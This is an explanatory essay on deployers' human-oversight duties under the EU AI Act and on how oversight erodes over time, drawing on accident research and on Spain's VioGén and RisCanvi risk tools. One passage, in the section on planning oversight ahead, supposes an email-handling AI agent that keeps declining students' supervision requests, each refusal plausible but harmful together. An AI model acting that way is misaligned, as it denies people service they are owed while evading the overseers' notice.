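# Deployer duties under the EU AI Act and the gradual erosion of human oversight

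## What deployers owe, and how oversight weakens over time

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes how the Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from highest to lowest: a short list of banned practices, high-risk uses, limited-risk uses, and uses with minimal or no risk.

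Most of the detailed rules on high-risk uses bind the companies that build the systems. A shorter set binds the organisations that use them. Its central requirement is human oversight, which means that a competent person must watch the system and be able to overrule it. Someone who checks a system's output every working day for two years and finds it nearly always right is unlikely to check as closely at the end as in the first week. It therefore matters whether a legal duty addresses oversight that has begun to weaken or only ensures that it starts well.

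### An employer buys a ranking tool

When a supermarket chain buys software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, the software company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Article 3 of the Act defines both terms, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the latest changes marked. A public authority or a sole trader can also be a deployer. The term excludes only people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If the chain wrote its own ranking software and used it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

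Deployers' duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. One is by being used in an area listed in *Annex III*. The artificialintelligenceact.eu copy lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits (including credit scoring), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The supermarket's tool falls under point 4(a), which covers systems meant to filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

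The other route to high-risk status is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and called the 2026 amendment below, narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery into a part of Annex I that the deployer duties do not cover.

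Some systems used in an Annex III area are not high-risk because their role is too minor. For example, software that only schedules interviews performs a narrow procedural task. But a system in one of these areas is always high-risk if it profiles people.

Human involvement alone does not stop a system from being classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page of worked examples describes a tool much like the supermarket's. Recruiters may review, override or supplement its rankings, but the Commission still classes it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reaches the same conclusion for employers in its *Employment Spotlight*, based on the Commission's draft guidelines.

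Two other examples on the Commission's page describe oversight that has become a formality. In one, an employer screens applicants with a background-check system, and a human nominally reviews the results, but the risk scores largely determine who advances. In the other, a ride-hailing platform has formal human oversight of drivers' pay, but the algorithm alone sets the rates and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission wrote these examples to explain classification, but it also presents this kind of oversight as ordinary in a workplace.

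### How the duties pass down the chain

Oversight under the Act begins with the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer assigns a person to oversee the system, and the provider must enable that person to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

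Article 14 concerns what a product lets people do, so a ranking tool with an excellent override button can have a compliant design even if no recruiter has used the button for months.

The provider then writes the instructions for use, which tell the deployer how to use, oversee and monitor the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires them to include, among other things, the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, the human oversight measures and, where relevant, a description of how to collect and read the system's logs. The instructions must also list the maintenance measures that the software and hardware need, "including their frequency". The item on human oversight measures has no matching requirement, so providers can choose whether to specify how often someone should check the people overseeing the system.

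The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to use the system in line with the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". These duties have less substance when the instructions are thin, because the deployer has little to follow. The article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The supermarket chain thus decides how many recruiters review the rankings, how many minutes each shortlist gets, and whether a recruiter who overrules the tool has to justify it to a manager. These arrangements are the most likely to change under pressure of work.

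The main deployer duties, with the dates from which they apply, are these:

| Duty | Article | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff (all AI systems, high-risk or not) | 4 | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Follow the instructions for use | 26(1) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Assign human oversight to competent people | 26(2) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
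| Keep input data relevant and representative, where the deployer controls it | 26(4) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor operation, report risks and serious incidents, suspend use where needed | 26(5) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | 26(6) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Tell workers and their representatives before use at the workplace | 26(7) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
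| Tell people that a system makes or assists decisions about them | 26(11) | 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |
| Carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (certain deployers) | 27 | 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |

The fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA, is a written study of how a planned use could harm people's rights. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers complete it before first use, update it when circumstances change, and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

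Only the literacy duty in the table already applies, in a softened form since July 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's 2026 amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. In most cases, systems on the market before the new dates stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. Nobody has yet observed a deployer working under Article 26 for a year or two, so any judgement of how the duties will hold up has to rely on their wording and on experience with oversight elsewhere.

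### Why careful practice slides

Much of that experience comes from industrial safety, where researchers have studied for decades how sound procedures decay without anyone deciding to abandon them. The best-known description of this process is Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which represents an organisation's daily work as a point moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes more than staff will bear if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen.

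People inside this space constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of particles in a fluid. Management steadily pushes for efficiency, away from the economic boundary, while staff drift toward less effort, away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move the work toward the third boundary. Safety campaigns counter this movement, but they have to be sustained because the two pressures never stop.

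Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes extra equipment fitted by the shipyard, excess truck loads, too many passengers, a berth that did not suit the vessel, time pressure from operations managers and the crew's own working habits. People in different departments had cut costs at different times, each in a way that made sense given what they knew, but none of them could see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had already used. Rasmussen also doubted that written rules could keep such a system safe. He wrote that in practice rules and instructions "are never followed to the letter", and gave the example of civil servants, who can strike simply by following them exactly.

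His account explains why work moves. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why insiders fail to notice, in her work on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, had shown trouble on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers applied fixes, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan described an incremental descent into poor judgement and found no misconduct. She called the mechanism the normalization of deviance, in which people see evidence that something is wrong, accept it, and then treat the accepted state as normal. NASA held reviews, but each one took the outcome of the previous review as its standard, so the benchmark moved along with the practice. Nobody compared what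 the agency tolerated in 1986 with the conservative standard of 1977, which it would have failed.

Scott Snook, who studied how American fighters accidentally shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, added a related idea called practical drift. Local teams adapt written procedures to their daily needs, and because nothing bad happens, the adapted version becomes the one they follow. The written version stays in the manual, and other teams may still be relying on it.

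The best-measured case comes from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who uses the phrase "drift into failure". His *Why we need new accident models* traces the maintenance history behind Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw assembly in its tail wore out. When the aircraft type's predecessor entered service in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing that assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours. It rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months, which for this airline meant about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear in the screw thread also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550.

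No one broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear check. Each extension saved time and money that the airline could measure immediately, while the reduction in safety went unseen as long as aircraft kept landing. No rule required technicians to record the wear they measured, so the organisation had no past measurements that could show a trend. Incident reports did not help either, because once the longer interval was approved, greasing the screw late by the old standard no longer counted as an incident.

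These accounts start from disasters and work backwards, an approach that almost always turns up a trail of small concessions. They are good evidence that drift can happen among competent people who follow the rules. But they cannot show how many organisations make similar concessions and come to no harm, or correct themselves, so they are poor evidence of how often drift happens.

### The same slide in AI oversight

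Oversight drift is the gradual weakening of human checks on a system in use, without anyone deciding to weaken them. In the supermarket chain, two recruiters might spend the first month reading every application beside the tool's ranking and arguing about the differences. By the sixth month the rankings have mostly looked sensible, and the recruiters open only the top twenty applications. They overrule the tool less, partly because they see fewer applications they might have ranked differently. When one recruiter leaves, the manager does not fill the post because the work is still getting done. A year later, the remaining recruiter has not ranked a stack of applications unaided for a long time, and a new colleague has never done it. Meanwhile, the chain has begun using the tool for warehouse jobs as well as the shop-floor jobs it was first tested on.

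This invented story illustrates the pressures Rasmussen describes. Faster reviews and an unfilled post save money, and a shorter reading list saves effort. The European Commission gives reason to expect the same in practice. It notes that caseworkers in employment agencies may rely heavily on ranking systems to manage large volumes of applications.

Drift can be harder to detect in hiring than in aviation. Alaska Airlines started with an interval of 300 hours, and an investigator could later compare each new interval with it. An employer that never wrote down how long a review should take has no such baseline. A crash eventually exposed the drift at Alaska Airlines, but an employer may never get comparable feedback. If the tool wrongly ranks a qualified applicant 140th, the applicant goes elsewhere and the employer never learns of the mistake.

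Automation bias is a person's tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It contributes to drift, the gradual weakening of oversight in an organisation, but it can be strong from a reviewer's first day. Drift can also have other causes. Halving the review team, for example, weakens oversight even if the remaining reviewers are sceptical. Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. This may help, but a reviewer who is aware of the bias may still have only forty seconds to assess each application.

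Oversight drift also differs from model drift, in which the system's accuracy changes, for instance because applicants start to hold qualifications that were rare in its training data. The Act addresses model drift through duties on providers. Article 15, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and requires measures against feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale.

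A single statistic can hide which of the two is happening. The override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change or reject, depends on both the machine and the people. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they overturn by mistake, then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If *f* is zero, for simplicity, and the tool misjudges 80 of every 1,000 applicants, recruiters who catch 60 of those errors have an override rate of 6% and miss 20. A year later, the dashboard shows an override rate of 2%. The tool could be as fallible as before, with recruiters now catching only 20 of the 80 errors and missing 60, three times as many. The same 2% could also appear if the provider has improved the tool so that it misjudges only 27 applicants, and recruiters, as alert as before, catch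 20 of those errors and miss 7.

A falling override rate therefore warrants investigation but proves nothing by itself. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to establish the right answers independently, for example by having a second reviewer assess a sample of applications without seeing the rankings. These checks cost money, and busy organisations tend to drop them unless something makes them continue.

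### Four questions to put to each duty

Whether the law counters the gradual weakening of oversight depends first on when deployers must perform each duty. A deployer meets a set-up duty, such as telling workers about a system before it enters the workplace, once, before or at first use. A standing duty, such as keeping input data relevant, applies throughout use but sets no date for checking that the deployer still meets it. Deployers must perform a recurring duty again at fixed intervals. Article 26 contains only one recurring duty, and it is narrow. Under the European Commission's text of the article, deployers that use systems to identify people from biometric data after the event, chiefly police forces, must report on that use every year.

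The drift literature suggests four questions that separate duties acting against drift from duties that only secure a sound start.

1. Does it continue after first use? On day one the recruiters are attentive and the staffing plan is fresh. A duty that ends there ends before the problem begins.
2. Does it look at the people as well as the system? A deployer can track the tool's accuracy faithfully and learn nothing about whether anyone still reads the applications.
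3. Does a date or an outside event force a new check? At Alaska Airlines each longer interval looked reasonable at the time. Before Challenger's last flight engineers did warn about the cold, but, as Columbia Magazine notes, they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers. An organisation that reviews its oversight only when it senses a problem will tend to review it too late.
4. Does anyone outside the organisation learn the result? Insiders compare this year with last year. An outsider with the original plan in hand can compare this year with the start.

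Favourable answers to all four questions would not guarantee that oversight lasts. The wear check at Alaska Airlines was recurring, and a regulator knew about it. The interval still grew, because the people burdened by the checks could propose a longer interval and the regulator judged each proposal against the previous one. For the third question, then, it matters who sets the date of a check and who can move it. An interval fixed in legislation is much harder to lengthen than one in a company's own manual. For the fourth, it matters what information the outsider receives. An authority that is told only that oversight is in place cannot see that reviews which once took ten minutes now take one.

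## Human oversight by competent staff

Of all the deployer duties in the AI Act, Article 26(2) most directly concerns the person overseeing the system. Its single sentence requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. The Act does not define these four terms. For most high-risk systems, it also does not specify how many overseers are needed, the minimum time they must spend on each decision, or when they must be reassessed.

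### What each word requires

"Natural persons" are human beings, so the supermarket chain cannot meet the duty by having one program supervise another. Human reviewers may still have AI do the work on their own initiative. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, recalls news reports that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. The contractors were not overseers in the Act's sense, but anyone who reviews large volumes of work faces the same temptation.

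The competence overseers need depends on Article 14(4), which lists what the provider must enable them to do, from interpreting the output to stopping the system. To do these things, a recruiter needs to know both the tool, for instance that it reads scanned CVs badly, and the work being recruited for. Only someone who knows what a night-shift supervisor does can see that the applicant ranked 140th would do the job well. Article 14(4) applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the depth of knowledge required varies with the system.

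A deployer cannot always supply the first kind of knowledge. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with an Italian bank on a hypothetical hiring system that relies on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the system's provider may struggle to get technical information from the model's developer. The deployer then lacks that information too, and its recruiters have to interpret scores that nobody involved can fully explain.

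The Act lists training separately from competence, so twenty years of experience in hiring do not replace instruction on the tool. The Act doesn't say how often that instruction must be refreshed, although skills fade with disuse.

Authority means that the overseer can act on a disagreement. Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to reverse its output. Formal permission is worth little if using it puts the overseer at a disadvantage. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) describes how a Spanish official who contradicts a risk score has to justify the decision in writing and takes the blame alone if it goes wrong, while one who follows a mistaken score can point to the protocol. Article 26 does not protect an overseer from dismissal for overruling a system too often.

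Support is the broadest of the four terms and plausibly covers time, staffing, usable tools and managers who back a reasonable override. A recruiter brings competence to the job, but the employer has to keep providing support, so support is the first of the four to erode under cost pressure.

Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, which is in tension with this requirement. The two paragraphs are compatible if the law fixes the result and the deployer chooses the means. The supermarket chain may give the work to two recruiters with long time slots or five with short ones, but it may not staff the task so thinly that the overseers lack the support they need. Since no one states in advance how much support is necessary, an authority would have to prove afterwards that there was too little.

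### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on a camera image with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so many of the likeliest users may be exempt.

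The two-person check applies to each decision, so it is harder to erode than a general appointment. If the second confirmation is missing, an inspector can see that in the file years later. The check's value depends on the requirement that the two reviewers verify each match "separately". If each reviewer misses one false match in five and they work independently, both will miss only one in 25. If the second reviewer habitually confirms whatever the first has approved, the rate returns to one in five, even though the file still shows two confirmations.

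### An appointment or a lasting condition

How well Article 26(2) protects against the gradual erosion of oversight depends on how "shall assign" is interpreted. The deployer could fulfil the duty once it appoints a qualified person. Alternatively, the duty could continue for as long as the system is in use, in which case the deployer breaches it if the overseer loses the necessary competence or authority.

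The wording gives some support to the first reading, that the duty applies only when staff are assigned. Assigning happens at a particular moment, whereas neighbouring paragraphs use verbs for continuing duties, such as "monitor" operation and "keep" logs. But the same article is explicit when a duty applies at set-up. Employers must inform workers "before putting into service or using" a system at the workplace, and paragraph 2 contains no such limit. It refers to persons who "have" the four attributes, in the present tense. It also makes little sense to treat support, one of those attributes, as something a person needs only on the day of appointment. Article 14(1) also favours a continuing duty, since it requires systems that people can oversee effectively throughout the period of use.

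Recital 91, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, strengthens the second reading. It states that deployers should ensure that the people assigned to oversight have the competence (including AI literacy), training and authority to do their tasks properly. "Ensure" implies a continuing duty, and here it applies to people who already hold the role. A recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks, but courts use recitals to choose between readings that the article's wording allows.

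The drafting history gives less support to reading the duty as a continuing one. Article 29 of the European Parliament's June 2023 negotiating position would have required deployers to implement human oversight to the extent that they controlled the system, and to ensure that overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the resources for effective supervision. The Council, which represents the national governments, had proposed a shorter duty to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. The final article keeps the Council's wording and adds "support". It omits Parliament's express duty to implement oversight, its reference to resources and its standard of effective supervision. A deployer's lawyer could argue that the legislators had wording for a continuing duty before them and chose the weaker verb "assign". However, even Parliament's version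 set no date for re-examining overseers, and the regular monitoring it required was of robustness and cybersecurity measures.

The second reading, which makes Article 26(2) a standing duty, is better on balance. The two readings differ in practice when circumstances change after the supermarket chain has appointed a well-qualified recruiter.

| Change after the first year | Duty as an appointment | Duty as a lasting condition |
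|---|---|---|
| The only overseer leaves and nobody takes over | Breach | Breach |
| The provider changes the tool and the overseer never learns how it now works | No breach | Breach |
| A manager begins to block most overrides | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Applications triple while staffing stays the same | No breach | Breach once support is too thin |
| The overseer keeps the skill, authority and time but stops reading closely | No breach | Probably no breach |

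The last row shows the limit of the duty on either reading. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and an inattentive recruiter may still have all of these. Such a case would fit better under Article 26(1), which requires deployers to use the system in line with its instructions, but only if those instructions describe how to carry out a review.

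### VioGén, the Spanish police tool

Two long-running Spanish deployments show that officials can be free to depart from a score and still hardly do so. The Act's deployer duties do not yet apply to either deployment, and some of the formulas may be too simple to count as AI under the Act, so these cases are evidence about human oversight rather than compliance.

VioGén, which dates from 2007, is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for following cases of violence against women by partners and former partners. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes how it works. When a woman reports violence, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators on a form as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to extreme, and the level determines which protection measures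 the police take. Eticas audited the system from outside because the ministry never gave it access to the original data.

Officers use a second form to update the score within 72 hours if the risk is extreme, within 7 days if it is high, every 30 days if it is medium and every 60 days if it is low. Under this timetable, officers must reassess the woman's situation, but no one has to review how they are using the score.

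Officers can raise the level but cannot lower it. This is a sensible precaution, since an underestimate can lead to a death, but it means the override rate leaves out cases where an officer thinks the score is too high. If Article 14 applied, the provider would need to show that this one-way override is appropriate and proportionate.

According to Eticas, officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, but this figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, not from the audit's own data. Much of the later literature repeats it. Martínez Cristóbal cites Eticas for his figure of about 5% changed scores, and Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, cites Eticas for the 95%. Spanish officials also gave a figure of about 95% in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which may be a new count or the old one repeated. All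 of these sources could therefore rest on a single measurement.

A high acceptance rate is not a fault if the scores are good, but the evidence on their quality is mixed. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, the system had scored 55 of the women (56%) as being at negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of all women killed since 2007 after an assessment.) In 2021, about 87% of active cases were at these two lowest levels, according to official figures that Eticas reproduces. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that women with higher scores were in more danger and that officers had reason to take the scores seriously. But Interior Ministry figures in the newspaper's report show that about 8% of the women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm, so an alert officer had many opportunities to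 improve on the scores.

Several features of the job discourage this. Officers who disagree with the software have to write an additional report, as Martínez Cristóbal notes, and the specialised units are overloaded. The designers also set the thresholds between risk levels partly according to the resources available for protection, so an officer who raises a score may be requesting patrols that aren't available.

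A regulator checking Spanish police against Article 26(2), which requires competence, training, authority and support, might find most of these in place. According to The New York Times, officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, and they have the authority to raise it. They seem to lack support, because they are short of time and face extra paperwork. These deficiencies are the hardest to establish from a staffing plan.

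In January 2025 the Spanish government announced an overhaul of the system after officials faced questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Sanz Gallardo describes the resulting system, VioGén 2, which abolishes the "no risk" level, requires officers to collect contextual information in interviews and introduces personalised protection plans. She thinks these changes leave more room for human judgement. They give officers better information, but she mentions no measurement of whether officers now depart from the score more often or more accurately.

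### RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool

RisCanvi estimates the risk that inmates in Catalan prisons will reoffend, harm themselves, attack others in prison or break the terms of their leave. The prison service introduced it in 2009 and uses it in decisions on leave, transfers and parole. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official at the Catalan justice department, said that some 750 psychologists, social workers and other staff used it every day. They interview each inmate every six months and enter the answers in either a short form with 10 items or a full one with 43. About a hundred of them are validators, who check whether the resulting risk level fits the information.

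This arrangement is stronger in principle than VioGén's because checking the output is a distinct role. Yet Camps said that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". Another figure in circulation, that validators depart from the algorithm in about 3% of cases, is consistent with his remark. But little evidence supports either figure. In 2024 Gemma Galdon Clavell, the head of Eticas, said that no one had measured how staff handle the tool's suggestions (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*).

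A second audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), does contain percentages of about that size, such as 2.53% and 3.55%. The auditors rebuilt the algorithm, and these percentages are how often their copy gave a different risk level from the one in the prison records. They measure the copy's accuracy, not how often validators overruled the original.

Dribia shows how many of the tool's errors there were to overrule. It had access to 220,672 evaluations from 2010 to 2021 and to follow-up data on people released in 2015. The full form rated as high risk only 27.71% of people who went on to reoffend violently, and 9.93% of those who did not. About 6.8% of people in the follow-up data reoffended violently. At these rates, in a group of 1,000 people, the tool would miss 49 of 68 violent reoffenders and wrongly flag 93 others, for a total of 142 errors. Validators who depart from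 the tool in 5% of cases would change 50 ratings, so 92 errors would remain even if every change were correct.

This standard is harsh, since no validator can foresee every crime and the 95% is an official's estimate across all types of risk. Still, near-total agreement is hard to explain by the tool's accuracy alone. Eticas' audit of RisCanvi, which Desmarais quotes, points to weak training. Eticas described the tool as "not trusted by many of those who work with it" and found that these staff received no training in how it works or weighs its factors. If staff distrust a tool and the decisions still match it, the agreement may come from the difficulty of challenging its results. Dribia found that the software had no documentation and that any question about it went to one consultant at an outside supplier, so a validator with doubts would have had little to consult.

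### What the Spanish figures cannot show

Neither figure shows oversight drift, because drift is a change over time and each figure is a single measurement. Detecting drift would require measuring override rates in the same workplace repeatedly, starting in the first months of use. Even then, a falling override rate could mean that the tool had improved. The 2014 study of VioGén came seven years after the system's launch, with no earlier figure for comparison. If the officials' 95% in 2024 was a new count, acceptance had stayed level for a decade, which would fit oversight that was weak from early on.

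Two observations suggest that officers may come to rely more on the automatic score over time. Eticas cites an observation from 2020 that officers relied on it more heavily when the pandemic increased their workload, although Eticas had no data on the effects. López-Ossorio, a researcher who has worked on VioGén's risk model, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust its result. He regards this as healthy because the tool reduces subjective bias. This trust could also be the first stage of the slide that Rasmussen and Vaughan described, and the published figures do not distinguish between the two.

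### Does a duty to oversee make matters worse?

The Spanish experience fits an argument that the American scholar Ben Green made before the Act became law. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the required checks. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human who has the final word. Front-line staff are then blamed for failures that began with the choice of tool. Green argues that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

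Martínez Cristóbal applies a similar argument to the Act and concludes that its oversight requirement is ineffective in practice. The evidence does not establish this, because the requirement does not yet bind deployers and the article relies on documents and earlier audits. The Spanish cases show that people with the right to override a system may rarely use it, but not what would have happened if the police had been legally required to give officers the necessary support.

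Green's remedy also applies mainly before adoption. Evidence that oversight works in a pilot project would have excluded some bad systems, but it goes out of date, as certificates do. Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, shares Green's doubts but proposes a remedy that extends further into the period of use. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), he argues that institutions should expect overseers to be incompetent or badly motivated some of the time, as democracies expect of office-holders. His principles include mandates that expire, decisions by more than one person and a duty to give reasons. Testing overseers fits this approach. The supermarket chain could slip applications with known ranking errors into the normal workload every few months and count how many its recruiters catch. This would measure attention directly, unlike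 a certificate or job description. Article 26(2) permits such tests but does not require them.

### Planning oversight ahead

It is also disputed whether the Act obliges deployers to carry out oversight at all. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the obligation is minimal. On its account, providers must design for oversight and describe the measures deployers should take, but deployers need not implement them. The duty to follow the instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms", and the duty to monitor requires only passive observation. The paper treats assigning competent people as the only explicit oversight duty on deployers, who are closest to the system's actual use.

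Deployers must implement the oversight measures in the provider's instructions, but this duty requires little when the instructions are vague. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use a system according to its instructions, and Article 13 requires the instructions to set out the oversight measures. Article 26(3) also refers to the deployer "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presupposes that implementing them is the deployer's job. However, if a provider writes only that a qualified person should review the output, the deployer has implemented the measure by appointing one.

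Gardhouse and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) address the same problem but read the deployer's duties more generously. Laux co-wrote the paper and was responsible for its legal analysis. The paper's example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Checking every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Looking only at totals would miss harmful patterns, such as the agent repeatedly declining students' requests for supervision, where each refusal looks reasonable but the refusals together cause harm.

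Baum and colleagues propose that the human overseer work mainly before and after the agent acts. The overseer first writes an agenda that sets out the rules, values and limits under which the agent operates and the conditions in which it must stop and ask. After the agent has acted, the overseer compares the records with the agenda and revises it for the next round. Baum and colleagues think Article 26(1) and (2) could oblige deployers to do this planning, because those paragraphs require organisational measures and competent overseers, and because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Their argument applies only to high-risk agents and depends on the assumption that watching and intervening are not effective enough by themselves. They also leave open whether writing such an agenda could modify the system so substantially that the deployer becomes its provider, with all of a provider's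 duties.

This proposal is attractive as a response to drift because it relies less on watching, which people do badly over long periods. The written agenda also gives later reviewers a baseline to compare with current practice, which an ordinary employer lacks. But the final step can also decay. If the supermarket chain used an agent to screen and contact applicants, and nobody read its records after the first quarter, the rules written for the first round of hiring would still govern applicants three years later. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the method can turn into "oversight theatre", in which an agenda and an inspection schedule satisfy a checklist but change nothing. They also leave open how much inspection people can do before they lose vigilance. They read Article 26 as a duty to plan, and possibly to inspect, but do not specify how often inspections should take place.

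### The four questions

On the better reading, the duty continues after first use, so a deployer is in breach if its overseers no longer have the necessary competence, training, authority or support, even if they were suitable when appointed. Until a court or the Commission confirms this reading, a deployer can defend the narrower view that the duty does not continue after first use.

The second question is whether the duty covers the people as well as the system. Article 26(2) does better on this than any other deployer duty that applies only to high-risk systems, because it is about the people. But it sets requirements for their attributes and working conditions, not their performance, so a recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it may still comply.

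No deadline or outside event forces a deployer to recheck an overseer's competence, even five years after training. Providers could fill this gap by specifying in the instructions for use how often to test overseers, and Article 26(1) would then require deployers to do so. But providers have little commercial reason to make their product more burdensome than a competitor's.

People outside the organisation do not routinely learn the result either. Article 26(2) does not require deployers to report who their overseers are, how many cases each one handles or how often they disagree with the system. Deployers must cooperate when an authority takes action, but the authority has to suspect a problem first. In Spain, the pressure to re-examine VioGén came from journalists and from the deaths of women the system had scored as low risk.

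## AI literacy and the upkeep of skill

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign trained people to oversight but sets no schedule for retraining them. Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to every AI system and could in principle fill that gap. Article 3 defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

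### The two versions of Article 4

The European Commission's *Article 4* page reproduces the 2024 wording, which required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI systems on their behalf. Since July 2026, the European Union's amendment has required them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people. The amendment also specifies that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

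Both versions tell organisations to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. A recruiter who uses AI to rank job applicants therefore needs different training from a warehouse manager who uses it to plan deliveries.

The 2024 version required a sufficient level of AI literacy, though the words "to their best extent" excused an employer that tried and fell short. Staff can fall below a level they once reached. Suppose the supermarket chain sends its recruiters on a half-day course, where they learn that the ranking tool reads scanned CVs badly, and two years later they have forgotten it. Under the 2024 text, an authority could argue that their literacy was no longer sufficient and that the chain had to act. Under the 2026 text, the chain can answer that it supported its recruiters' development and does not have to ensure that any of them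 reaches a particular level. The authority could reasonably reply that development is a process, which one old course does not support, but it would still have no level to measure the recruiters against.

The amendment removed a benchmark, but neither the original nor the amended version sets an interval for refresher training or requires a test of what people remember.

### Why the legislators softened the duty

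In recital 8 of the amendment, the legislators explain the change by citing stakeholders, who said that a strict obligation to ensure sufficient literacy did not suit every type of provider and deployer. They also cite data showing an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises, but give no figures. They add that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible sanctions.

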